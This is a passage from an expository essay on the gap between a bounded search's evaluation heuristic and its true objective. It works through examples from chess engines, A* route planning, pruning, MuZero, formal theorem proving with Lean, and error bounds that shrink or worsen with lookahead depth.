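# The gap between a bounded search's evaluation heuristic and its objective

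## What does a search with limited computation actually maximize?

In computer science, a search is a procedure that generates options, evaluates where each one leads, and returns the one with the best score. Chess engines work this way, as do route planners and language-model systems that write several programs and submit one. Each has an objective, the criterion the search is nominally for, such as winning the game or passing the tests. Most can't compute how well an option serves that objective in the time available, so they rank the options by an estimate that takes less computation. Sometimes the estimate ranks the options differently than the objective would, and then it is unclear what the search is maximizing, or what it means to say that a chess program is trying to win.

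X is the objective, and X(a) is the true value of option a under it. V is the estimate of that value, and the evaluator is the function that produces V. The search budget, N, is the computation allowed for one decision, counted in positions, simulations or samples.

### Shannon's argument

Chess has an exact objective, which makes the substitution easy to see. The game tree starts at the current position and branches for every legal move, then for every reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a terminal position, where the rules fix the result. Values are then worked out backwards from these results. A position with White to move is worth as much as the best position White can reach from it. A position with Black to move is worth as much as the reachable position that is worst for White, since Black will pick that one. This alternation of maximum and minimum is called minimax, and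 over the whole tree it labels every chess position a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. Programmers have done this calculation for positions with only a few pieces left and stored the answers in tablebases. A program with a tablebase plays these endings perfectly by looking moves up, but *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out that ordinary engines mostly offer no absolute guarantee.

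In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) explained why no machine could search every line of play from the opening position to the end of the game. He took about 30 legal moves as typical, which gives roughly 10^3 ways for White to move and Black to answer, and assumed a game of 40 such pairs. That makes 10^120 lines of play. He wrote that a machine examining one line per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. The division actually gives more than 10^106 years, but either is far too long. A dictionary with the right move for every position would need around 10^43 entries.

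Faster hardware barely reduces these figures. The engine Stockfish can search over 500 million positions per second on the best machines, which is 500 times the rate Shannon imagined but takes fewer than three zeros off the total. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that provably cannot change the answer, helps much more. At best it cuts the number of positions to about the square root, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021), but that would still leave about 10^60 positions out of 10^120.

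So the program has to stop early and score positions where the game is not over. The lookahead depth is how many moves ahead it searches, and the positions at the edge of the searched tree are its leaves. Shannon's example evaluator gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, added a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracted the opponent's total, calculated the same way. The king counted 200 so that it would outweigh everything else, and this was the only term in the formula that reflected checkmate.

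Minimax then treats the leaf scores as if they were game results. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's lowest-scoring replies give +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. This calculation uses only the scores, not who would eventually win the game. If the scores were exact, a machine could play perfectly by looking one move ahead and choosing the move with the highest score. Such an exact function exists for Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, and engineers had already built a machine that used it.

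V also differs from X in kind. An exact evaluator for chess would return only three values, while Shannon's returns a nearly continuous range. He thought this was right because winning is easy with an extra queen but may be very difficult with an extra pawn. That difference in difficulty matters only for players who make mistakes. Stockfish made this explicit in version 15.1 by adopting the convention that a score of +1 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent.

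Learned evaluations have since replaced hand-written formulas. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that trained a neural network on games against itself to estimate the expected result from any position. Stockfish removed its hand-written evaluation in version 16.1 (2024). The network in Stockfish 19 (2026) learned from hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a network from another engine, Leela, so its training targets were themselves estimates.

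Even with a heuristic to score positions, looking three moves ahead for each side in chess takes about 10^9 evaluations, or more than 16 minutes at a microsecond each. Shannon therefore proposed a second function to decide which moves to explore, and warned that it must not discard moves just because they look bad at first sight. Strong human players are far more selective than any machine he had in mind. In one experiment he cites, a chess master chose a move after considering 44 positions.

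A chess program can at least list every legal move, but a program controlling a robotic hand cannot list every action, because the joints can take any angle. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) sampled a small number of actions from a proposal distribution, a probability distribution over the possible actions, and planned over only those. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) builds on the same method. Similarly, when a language model writes several candidate programs, its own output distribution determines which programs are compared.

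### Three moves

Suppose a chess program is choosing between moves A, B and C. Fix the opponent, and fix how the program will play the rest of the game, so that each move has a definite true winning chance. (Under perfect play on both sides no move would have a winning chance of 0.60.)

| Move | True winning chance, X | Estimate, V |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.52 |

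The program plays A because A has the highest estimate, 0.70. Its regret, the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option it chose, is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. The estimates for B and C are slightly low, but they don't contribute to the regret because they are in the right order. The regret comes entirely from the estimate for A, which is high enough to move A from last place to first.

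Now suppose the program generates only A and C. It still plays A and its regret is still 0.10, but the loss has two sources. B never came up, and C lost to A. Write G for the set of options generated and â for the option chosen. Then

regret = [best X overall − best X in G] + [best X in G − X(â)].

The first bracket is the generation part and the second is the evaluation part. Neither can be negative. With A and C generated, they are 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05 and 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05. Other sets give other splits:

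| Generated | Played | Generation part | Evaluation part | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A, C | A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A | A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B, C | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program makes the same move with the same regret in three of these cases, so the move alone is not enough to identify which part of the search is at fault. In the last row, the evaluator is as wrong about A as before, but this error causes no regret because A never comes up.

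Repairing only the generator or only the evaluator may not recover the loss that the split assigns to it. The program that generates A and C, for example, would play C if it had a perfect evaluator and recover 0.05, as the split suggests. If it kept its current evaluator but also generated B, it would still play A. The 0.05 in the generation part would move to the evaluation part, and the program would win no more often.

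In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured both parts on 500 software repair tasks, where X is 1 if a candidate passes hidden tests and 0 if it fails. A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, made eight attempts at each task. At least one attempt was correct on 79.0% of the tasks, and a selector that did not see the hidden tests chose a correct one on 76.4%. If every task has some correct repair, average regret was 0.236, of which 0.210 came from generation and 0.026 from evaluation. Doubling the budget to sixteen attempts raised the 79.0% only to 79.2%. Better evaluation could therefore add very little here, and more draws from the same distribution would not help much either, at least at budgets of this size.

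The balance depends heavily on the task and on the information available to the selector. Sunkaraneni and colleagues held a different model's attempts fixed and changed only the evaluation, by giving the selector access to the code repository. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, against a ceiling of 79.2%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this shortfall the generation-verification gap and defines it as the share of problems with a correct answer among the samples, minus the share on which the system returns one.

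*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) divides the evaluation part again. Its system chose among candidate programs by running tests the model had written. When a correct and an incorrect program gave identical results on every test, no selection rule using only those results could distinguish them. At 500 attempts per task, this reduced performance by 5.4 to 18.6 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Poor use of the information in the tests reduced it by a further 4.3 to 7.7 points. On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, 57% of tasks had no correct candidate even after 500 attempts, so the evaluator was irrelevant to them.

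Generation and evaluation are harder to separate in tree search, because a program can generate a move and then hardly examine it. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela Chess Zero, an engine in the style of AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate after searching 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5% followed a different first move and 7.4% followed the move that begins the winning line. The engine had generated the winning move, so by the definition above the error belongs to evaluation. But its estimate of that move was low partly because it had searched the move too little, and its prior probabilities, 15.8% for the wrong move and 7.4% for the right one, had directed the search toward the wrong move from the start.

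### Maximizing X, maximizing V, and trying

The program in the example does not maximize X, because it played A when B was available and better. It does not even maximize X "as far as it can", because it had enough budget to choose B.

The answer "it maximizes V" is closer, and it is exactly right for a program that lists every option, scores each one and takes the highest. Few real searches do this. A program that draws its options from a proposal distribution maximizes V only over the options it drew. Classical engines prune on assumptions that can fail, such as that passing the turn would be worse than any real move. They may therefore miss the best minimax score under their own evaluator. AlphaZero instead picks its moves by how often its search visited them.

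A search can produce better results when it fails to maximize V. A machine translation model assigns a probability to every possible output, and a decoder looks for the most probable one, so V here is the model's probability. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, distinguishes search errors, where the decoder misses the highest-scoring translation, from model errors, where the model gives a worse translation the higher score. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Stahlberg and Byrne ran an exact search, which makes no search errors, and found that the top-scoring output was often the empty translation. They also linked the declining quality of wider approximate searches to the fall in search errors, which suggests that the ordinary decoders of the time did as well as they did partly because they often failed to maximize V.

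The remaining option is to say that the search "tries to maximize X". Shannon came close to using the word "try" when he dismissed two strategies, playing the first legal move on a list and playing a legal move at random, as "making no attempt to select good moves". That criticism does not fit his own program, even though the program would also lose to a strong player. Its formula includes material and mobility because they tend to go with winning, and it assigns the king a value because of checkmate. If someone showed that the weight on mobility was losing games, the designer would change it. But that is a fact about the designer, and it is not obvious how much of the trying can be attributed to the program.

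*On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta, 2018) compares lookahead search with two well-known economic accounts of agents who fall short of the best choice. Milton Friedman held that it does not matter whether people really optimize, provided they act as if they do. This does not help with the three moves, since a program that plays A over B is not acting as if it maximized the chance of winning. Herbert Simon wanted a standard of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity an agent has. That seems more promising, but it needs a definition of how good a choice must be for a given amount of computation. Anyone who hopes to prove that an AI system "tries" to maximize some goal will need that definition first.

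The search procedure alone doesn't determine what a program is trying to achieve. If every sign in Shannon's formula were reversed, the same program, with the same tree and budget, would search just as thoroughly for ways to give its queen away, and nobody would say it was trying to win. Whether a search aims at X must therefore depend on how V relates to X. A useful definition must allow that relation to fail on particular moves, as it does for move A.

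## Where in a search does an estimate stand in for the objective?

How far the estimate V can lead a search away from the objective X depends on how the search uses V. It may use V to decide what to examine first, what to discard, how to score a position where it stops, or which finished option to return. An error in V that slows the search slightly in one of these uses can make the result much worse in another.

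A small route-planning problem shows the difference. A driver wants the shortest route from a start to a goal, and all the roads are one-way. The route through town P takes a road of length 2 and then one of length 8, for a total of 10. The route through town Q takes a road of length 4 and then one of length 8, for a total of 12, so the driver should go through P. But at first the program has data only on the roads out of the start, so it has to estimate the remaining distance from each town.

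| Town | Distance from start, g | Estimated remaining distance, h | True remaining distance | f = g + h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Q | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Here V is the sum f, the estimated length of a whole route through the town, so lower values are better. The estimate for Q is 3 too low, which is enough to put Q ahead of P.

### Ordering what to examine

A* (pronounced "A star") is a route-finding algorithm that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. It uses f only to decide where to look next. The program keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet examined, which at first contains only the start. At each step it takes the place with the lowest f off the list, follows every road out of it, and records how far each neighbour is from the start by this route. A neighbour goes on the list if it is new or if this route to it is shorter than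 any found so far. The search ends when the program takes the goal off the list.

In the example, A* examines Q first, because 9 is less than 10, and reaches the goal at distance 12. It puts the goal on the list with f = 12 but doesn't stop, because P is ahead of it with f = 10. A* then examines P, reaches the goal again at distance 10, takes the goal off the list, and returns the right route. The bad estimate for Q added one unnecessary step.

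On any finite map with positive road lengths, A* returns a shortest route if one exists, provided that its heuristic h is admissible, meaning that h is zero at the goal and never overestimates the remaining distance. Straight-line distance is admissible because no road can be shorter.

To prove this, let C be the length of the shortest route, and suppose A* has not yet taken the goal off its list. Follow a shortest route from the start to the first place that A* has not yet examined at its true shortest distance, and call that place n. A* has examined the place just before n at its true shortest distance, so by then at the latest it recorded the true shortest distance to n and put n on the list. (If n is the start, it was there from the beginning.) So n is on the list now, with

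f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + (true remaining distance from n) = C.

A* always picks the place with the lowest f, so the next place it picks has f ≤ C. When that place is the goal, h is zero and f is the length of the route found. That length is at most C, and no route is shorter than C, so the route is a shortest one.

Almost the same argument covers weighted A*, which ranks places by g + W × h for some weight W above 1. The weight favours places that seem close to the goal, and the search usually finishes sooner. For the same place n,

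g(n) + W × h(n) ≤ W × (g(n) + true remaining distance from n) = W × C,

so the route it returns is at most W times as long as the shortest one. With W = 1.5, that means at most 50% longer. In the example, P now scores 2 + 12 = 14 and Q scores 4 + 7.5 = 11.5. The search examines Q, puts the goal on the list at 12, and takes it off before it ever examines P. It returns the route of length 12, where the guarantee allowed anything up to 15.

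*Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)* (2019) reports that W is widely believed to be a very loose bound, but found little published data on the point. It proposes a second bound, calculated after the search finishes. In the example, a better bound is already available because P is still on the list with an unweighted f of 10. No route can be shorter than 10, so the route found is at most 20% longer than the shortest one.

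The proof relies on examining places in strict order. A program that examines several places at once on different processors breaks that order. *Best-First Heuristic Search for Multicore Machines* (2014) points out that the program then has to establish the quality of its route by examining or ruling out every remaining place.

If h overestimates, f(n) can exceed C, but by no more than the overestimate at n. The route A* returns is therefore too long by at most the largest overestimate along a shortest route. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2025) proves this bound for the version of A* described here. For example, if the program estimated 11 for P instead of 8, P would have f = 13 and A* would return the route through Q. That route is 2 longer than the shortest, which is within the bound of 3.

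Heuristics learned by a neural network typically produce some overestimates. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained networks with a penalty for overestimating and reduced the rate to about one in a million on tables of Rubik's Cube positions. But the bound depends on the size of the overestimates, which a low rate doesn't limit.

Focal search avoids the problem by using two estimates. It uses an admissible f to determine which places are eligible, those whose f is at most w times the lowest f on the list, and any second estimate to choose among them. Since n is always on the list, the lowest f there is at most C, so an eligible goal is at distance w × C or less no matter how bad the second estimate is.

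A bad second estimate can still delay the search. If it keeps choosing places other than those with the lowest f, the lowest f doesn't rise and no new places become eligible. In *Probabilistic Focal Search*, Vu Duc, Le Huu and colleagues (2026) made the program examine a place with the lowest f on a random 30% of steps. On sliding-tile puzzles, the share of runs that found a solution within the limits rose from 44.3% to 83.6%. Both versions had the same guarantee.

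Chess programs also order moves before searching them. In Shannon's example, Black's best replies to White's three moves score +1, −7 and −6. Suppose alpha-beta search starts with the +1 move and scores all three replies. If the first reply it scores to the −7 move is the −7, it can skip the other two, because Black already has a reply that leaves White worse off than +1. The same can happen with the −6 move, so the search scores five leaves instead of nine. If the search takes the moves in the order −7, −6, +1, it has to score all nine, because each move is better for White than the one before. Both orders return +1 and lead the program to play the same move.

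Bad move ordering makes a fixed-depth alpha-beta search slower but doesn't change the value it returns. When the search has a time limit instead, a program that orders its moves badly will finish fewer levels of the tree, and may play a different move.

### Pruning

Alpha-beta discards replies only when it can show that they can't change the result. Branch and bound applies the same idea to optimization problems. It splits the options into groups and computes a bound for each group, a number that no option in the group can beat. It keeps the best complete option found so far, called the incumbent, and discards any group whose bound is no better than the incumbent's value.

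The user can also use the bounds to judge how good the incumbent is if the search has to stop early. Suppose the program in the example has explored all the routes through Q and found the route of length 12, but runs out of time before exploring the routes through P, which have a bound of 10. The shortest route then has a length between 10 and 12, so the program can report that its answer is at most 20% longer than the optimum. The user can check this without knowing the optimum, provided they know the bounds are valid.

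Valid bounds usually come from solving an easier problem. For the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, Vu Duc and colleagues use the shortest network of links that joins all the unvisited cities, plus the links needed to attach it to the part of the tour already built. Any way of completing the tour must also join those cities, so it can't be shorter than this bound.

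A bound that is valid but weak makes the search slower and the reported gap wider. An invalid bound can make the search report a suboptimal solution as optimal. If the program used the overestimate of 11 for P, its "bound" for P would be 13. It would discard P after finding the route of length 12, and then report that 12 was optimal.

At each step, beam search keeps a fixed number of partial options, the beam width, and deletes the rest without proving that they can't lead to a better solution. With a width of 1, it keeps Q, deletes P and returns the route of length 12, which is no worse than weighted A*'s result. If the second road from Q had length 80 instead of 8, A* and weighted A* would both return the route of length 10, because P would still be on the list when they computed that the route through Q has length 84. Beam search would return the route of length 84, because it deleted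 P over a difference of one unit in the estimates and can't restore it.

A width of 2 would be enough here, but on a larger map the right town could rank third. Some programs that search over a language model's reasoning have the same risk, because they rank partial solutions with a reward model that scores individual steps and delete the lowest-ranked ones.

A search can also prune more mildly. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (Fang and Wang, 2026) describes a tree search in which a language model repeatedly revises candidate prompts, programs or other solutions. Every candidate can be revised once, whatever its score. After that, a candidate in the bottom quarter of scores so far can't be revised again, but the search can still continue from its existing revision. A mistakenly low score therefore narrows the search in that area without closing it off,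 though with a budget of tens or hundreds of evaluations, the search may never return there.

### Scoring leaves

By the time A* returns a route, it has replaced every estimate along that route with measured road lengths. Depth-limited minimax still relies on estimated scores at its leaves, except where the game ends inside the tree.

Suppose the route planner worked this way, looking one road ahead and sending the driver to the town with the lowest f. It would choose Q and predict a total of 9, which is not the length of any route on the map. Because the roads are one-way, the driver would discover the true distance on arrival, too late to turn back. Chess programs face much the same problem after each move. They also can't get a certificate as easily as a route planner can, because the only bounds available without further work for a typical middlegame position are a win and a loss, which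 rule out no possible result.

A chess program can use the rules to compute the position after each move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019 as a successor to AlphaZero, has to learn to predict the effects of moves as well. One neural network turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second takes such a list and a move, and outputs a new list and any immediate reward. A third takes a list and outputs move probabilities and an expected result. The search builds its tree entirely from these outputs. DeepMind trained the three networks together on games MuZero had played, so that their predictions would match the rewards, the search's move choices, and the final results. The training does not require the lists to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

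MuZero's search uses an estimate in place of the objective everywhere in its tree. When AlphaZero's search reaches checkmate, the rules determine the exact result, so it needs no estimate. MuZero's search uses the rules only at the root, to list the legal moves. Deeper in the tree, it can consider illegal moves, and it can continue past the end of the game because it doesn't test for terminal positions. It relies on the networks having learned to give illegal moves a low probability and finished games the right value.

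A leaf score in MuZero can be wrong in two ways. The prediction network may misjudge the position, or the dynamics network may have produced numbers that correspond to a different position or to none at all. More search with the same networks does not necessarily correct either error. Yet MuZero played chess about as well as AlphaZero, so a search can use learned estimates of both the position and its value without an obvious loss of strength. The real rules still decided the result of every game MuZero trained on, which is how the objective influenced the estimates.

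### Making the final choice

A route planner can add up the road lengths once it has a complete route, so it doesn't need V to compare finished options. In many problems, finished options are as hard to judge as partial ones. One of Fang and Wang's tasks is to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The aim is an exact match, but the scorer measures similarity, so some wrong molecules that closely resemble the right one get high scores. If the search returns its highest-scoring candidate, no later step catches such a mistake.

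Theorem proving is the clearest example of the opposite arrangement, in which an estimate guides the search and an exact test decides what to accept. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a finished proof against the rules of logic. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that combines this checker with a tree search in the style of AlphaZero. A neural network proposes the next proof steps and estimates how many more the proof will need. Lean carries out each step and returns what remains to be proved. An attempt ends when Lean verifies a proof or the budget runs out.

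Errors in the network can make AlphaProof search in the wrong places, but they can't make it accept an invalid proof. Increasing the search budget from 2 minutes to 12 hours of computation on one of Google's AI chips raised the share of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems it proved from 33.2% to 43.7%. Training also helped, as the final network solved about 30% of the problems with only 300 simulations each, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more search.

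Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, work out how bad guidance uses up a budget. Any valid proof counts as success, so a step that departs from the known proof may do no harm. It may also lead into a branch that consumes many attempts before the search returns. In a simplified version of their model, a proof has L steps, the budget is N attempts, and each wrong step costs κ attempts. The search then does no better than one with a budget of

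L + (N − L)/κ

in which each wrong step costs a single attempt. For a 10-step proof with a budget of 100, wrong steps that cost 9 attempts each reduce the effective budget to 20.

In AlphaProof Nexus, a later system, the estimate and the test disagree. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, needed a way to rank unfinished proofs because Lean checks only whether a proof is complete. They had language models compare the drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the ratings helped determine which drafts the system would develop further. The system solved 9 of 353 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

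Tsoukalas and colleagues then looked at the highest-rated drafts for a sample of the problems the system had failed to solve. Many moved the entire difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Others relied on nonexistent lemmas that the model described as known results. A search that returned its highest-rated draft would have presented these as proofs. Here they only wasted computation, because Lean does not accept proofs with gaps.

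The same arrangement now succeeds on most problems of undergraduate-competition difficulty. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a public service that proved 670 of 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection drawn from the Putnam competition, at an average of $0.17 per problem. A separate checker confirms that the system has not altered the user's statement, rejects gaps and unapproved axioms, and rechecks the proof with the kernel. Across eight benchmarks, the service proved 1,896 of 2,012 statements. It showed that at least 12 of the other 116 were false as written, so those were not failures of guidance.

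### Whether the formal statement is the right one

One of those 12 was a claim about a program, stated without a condition it needed, though whoever wrote it presumably meant something true. The kernel checks the formal statement exactly, but a person or a language model wrote that statement to express an informal claim. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, calls a formal statement that fails to capture the intended one a misformalization. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations so far.

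An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that were unfaithful to the originals. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard, and four could not be proved as written. The other three were weaker than intended. These are the most troubling, because a system could prove one of them and pass every check without proving the intended theorem.

Sometimes the original problem statement is unclear too. Two of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved refer to the "density" of a set of whole numbers, a term with several technical meanings. The system first found proofs using one of these meanings. After the statements were corrected to use "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, the system solved both again. When an AI system called Aristotle proved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, the published wording was vague and Erdős's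 intent was unclear, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

Some of these errors can be caught automatically. Before attempting each of 492 conjectures about number sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues' system had to prove that the formal definition of the sequence produced the correct first few terms. This tests the definition, but not the conjecture's claim about the sequence. *OEIS Open* (2026), which reuses these statements to compare language models, reports that some are probably still wrong. People reviewed the 44 conjectures that the system proved, and *Formal Conjectures* also requires a person to inspect any result on an open problem.

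## Does searching deeper reduce the harm done by a wrong estimate?

A depth-limited search works out everything inside its tree from the rules and uses the evaluator only at the leaves. For a large class of planning problems, there is a guaranteed limit on the harm the evaluator's errors can do, and this limit shrinks as the search deepens and the leaves move further from the decision. But the guarantee relies on an assumption that chess doesn't satisfy, and in some games a program with a fixed evaluator chooses worse moves the deeper it searches.

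### A guarantee that improves with depth

The guarantee applies when a program collects a payoff at every step and early payoffs count more than late ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much more: a payoff k steps from now counts γ^k times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step and 0.35 after ten. The objective X is the expected discounted total. Let X*(s) be the highest total that any way of acting can achieve from state s, and suppose the estimate V(s) is within ε of X*(s) in every state. A greedy program looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest

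payoff + γ × V(next state).

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened a textbook result and proved that such a program's total falls short of the best possible by at most

2γε/(1 − γ).

Using V in place of X* changes the score of any action by at most γε. The program may therefore score the best action up to γε too low and a worse one up to γε too high, so the action it picks is at most 2γε worse than the best. Let L be the largest loss from any starting state. This loss is at most 2γε from the current action plus γL from everything after it, so L ≤ 2γε + γL. Solving for L gives the bound, L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

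With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, each action can lose up to 0.09, and the total loss is at most 0.90. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible total payoff is 10, so the program loses at most 9% of that.

The loss can be this large. Suppose a machine can keep running, which scores −0.09 per step, or shut down, which scores 0 and ends all further activity. The best total is 0 in both states, because a running machine can shut down at once. Suppose the estimate is 0.05 for the running state and −0.05 for the shut-down state. Running for another step then scores −0.09 + 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.045, and shutting down scores 0.9 × −0.05 = −0.045. If the program breaks ties in favour of running, it keeps the machine running forever and loses 0.90 in total. Each estimate is off by only 0.05, but the loss grows because the program repeats the same mistake at every step.

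Looking two steps ahead is enough to correct this. Running twice scores −0.09 − 0.081 + 0.81 × 0.05 = −0.1305, while shutting down immediately scores 0.81 × −0.05 = −0.0405. The deeper search includes more of the real costs and multiplies the estimate by a smaller factor.

The general result for h steps of lookahead follows from an observation by Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. Looking h steps ahead is equivalent to looking one step ahead with a better estimate, the one that results from working backwards through the other h − 1 steps. Each backward step multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so the better estimate is within γ^(h−1)ε of X*. Putting this in place of ε in Singh and Yee's bound gives

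2γ^h ε/(1 − γ).

This bound applies to a program that takes the first action of its plan and then plans again. A program that carries out all h steps before planning again uses the estimate only once every h steps. If we treat those h steps as a single move, the same argument gives a bound of 2γ^h ε/(1 − γ^h), provided the plan covers every possible outcome at each step. A bound in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) has this form, with further terms for errors in the program's model of the world and in its optimization.

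| Lookahead, h | Bound when replanning at every step | Bound when carrying out the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

(γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 throughout.)

The computation grows much faster than the bound shrinks. At γ = 0.9, halving the first bound takes seven more steps of lookahead. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) covers problems in which the program has only partial information about the state, so its tree branches for each action and possible observation. With 4 actions and 5 observations, seven more steps multiply the number of branches by 20^7, or about 1.3 billion.

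Still, if the numbers of states and actions are finite, some depth is enough to make every choice optimal. An h-step search can prefer a worse action only if the true difference in value is at most 2γ^h ε, and as h grows, this bound falls below the smallest nonzero difference in the problem. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, reports a belief that long lookahead is also the main reason for the success of AlphaZero and similar chess programs, and that the trained evaluator likely contributes less. He points out that AlphaZero doesn't simply play the move its network suggests, because the network alone is too inaccurate.

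ε is hard to find in practice because it depends on the unknown X*. Singh and Yee bound it using δ, the largest change in any state's estimate when the estimate is recomputed from one step ahead. ε is at most δ/(1 − γ), so when γ = 0.9, a δ of 0.005 guarantees ε ≤ 0.05. But δ is the maximum over every state, and a trained network may be accurate only in the states that appeared in its training.

### When a deeper search scores lower

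The bound limits only how large the loss can be, so the actual loss can rise with depth even as the bound falls. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) found that this often happens. They added a tree search to programs already trained to play Atari video games. The search used an exact emulator of the game, so every state and reward inside the tree was correct, and only the values at the leaves came from the network. In many games the score fell, sometimes to the level of random play. The fall was greatest at a depth of one step.

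In one position from Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball, the ball is dropping and the correct move is left. The network ranks left highest when it evaluates the current position directly. By the end of training, the program almost always moved left in such positions, so it rarely reached the states that follow other moves. The network overestimates those unfamiliar states, so a one-step search moves right. Across whole games of Breakout, the program with one-step search chose the same move as the original program in only 18% of states. In Frostbite, another game, the figure was 1.96%.

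Hallak and colleagues penalized every branch that starts with an action other than the network's own choice. The size of the penalty depends on how much the estimates change when the program recomputes them from one step ahead. With this correction, scores rose steadily as depth increased, and at depth 4 they were often more than double those of the original program. The researchers tuned the strength of the penalty, which may account for some of the gain.

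They also trained new programs that used the search from the beginning, without the penalty. After two days of training on the same hardware, programs searching to depth 4 outscored those searching to depth 1 in all five games reported. Their networks learned from the states the search reached. So whether more depth helps can depend on whether the evaluator was trained for the positions at that depth, which is separate from its average accuracy.

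### Games without a discount

A win in chess is worth the same on move 60 as on move 20, so γ = 1 and the bound divides by zero. Errors at the leaves also no longer shrink as the search backs them up to the root. If every leaf score is within ε of the true value, taking maxima and minima only guarantees that the root's value is also within ε. The chosen move can therefore be up to 2ε worse than the best one at any search depth short of the end of the game.

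This bound is useless for a game that ends only in a win (1) or a loss (0). If ε is below 0.5, every won position scores above 0.5 and every lost one below it, so the program plays perfectly with one move of lookahead. If ε is 0.5 or more, the bound is at least 1, and no move can lower the result by more than 1 anyway. Misjudging a single position anywhere in the game by 0.5 or more makes ε that large.

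A designer could add an artificial discount by making a win in m moves worth γ^m. Singh and Yee warn that a program may then have a small loss even if it fails completely. At γ = 0.9, a win 40 moves away is worth 0.015, so if the program never wins, its loss is only 0.015. At γ = 0.99, the same win is worth a more reasonable 0.67, but with ε = 0.05 and ten moves of lookahead, the bound on the loss is 9.0, even though no win is worth more than 1.

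Another approach uses the fact that games end. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) analyses undiscounted problems that last H steps. The program computes its values backwards from the end in blocks of h steps, with an error of up to ε added in each block, and its total loss is at most 2Hε/h. For 80 steps, blocks of 10 and ε = 0.05, that is 0.8. This bound falls with depth, but in this example it is barely below the full value of a win. It also assumes a single decision-maker with no opponent. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) extends the earlier kind of loss analysis to programs that plan for the worst outcome instead of the average one.

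These results all bound an evaluator's largest error. In a win-or-lose game, it is more informative to know how often the evaluator is wrong and how that frequency changes as minimax passes scores up the tree.

### Lookahead pathology

In the early 1980s Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found that in simple artificial games, a minimax search could make worse decisions as it looked further ahead, even with a fairly accurate evaluator. Researchers call this lookahead pathology.

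In a game where every position has two moves, a position is won for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if both moves leave the opponent in a won one. If each position at the bottom of the tree is independently won with probability p, then a position one level up is lost with probability p² and won with probability 1 − p². The win rate stays the same from level to level only if p = 1 − p², which gives p ≈ 0.618. For any other p, the levels far above the bottom are almost all won or almost all lost, so the result of a deep game is nearly certain before play starts.

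At the stable rate, 76.4% of won positions have exactly one winning move, and both moves win in the other 23.6%. (The chance that exactly one of two moves wins is 2 × 0.618 × 0.382. Dividing this by 0.618, the chance that the position is won at all, gives 0.764.)

Now let an evaluator label each leaf won or lost, with independent errors. Write w for the share of won positions it labels lost, and l for the share of lost positions it labels won. One level up, minimax labels a lost position correctly only if the labels on both of the positions below it are correct, so

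new l = 1 − (1 − w)².

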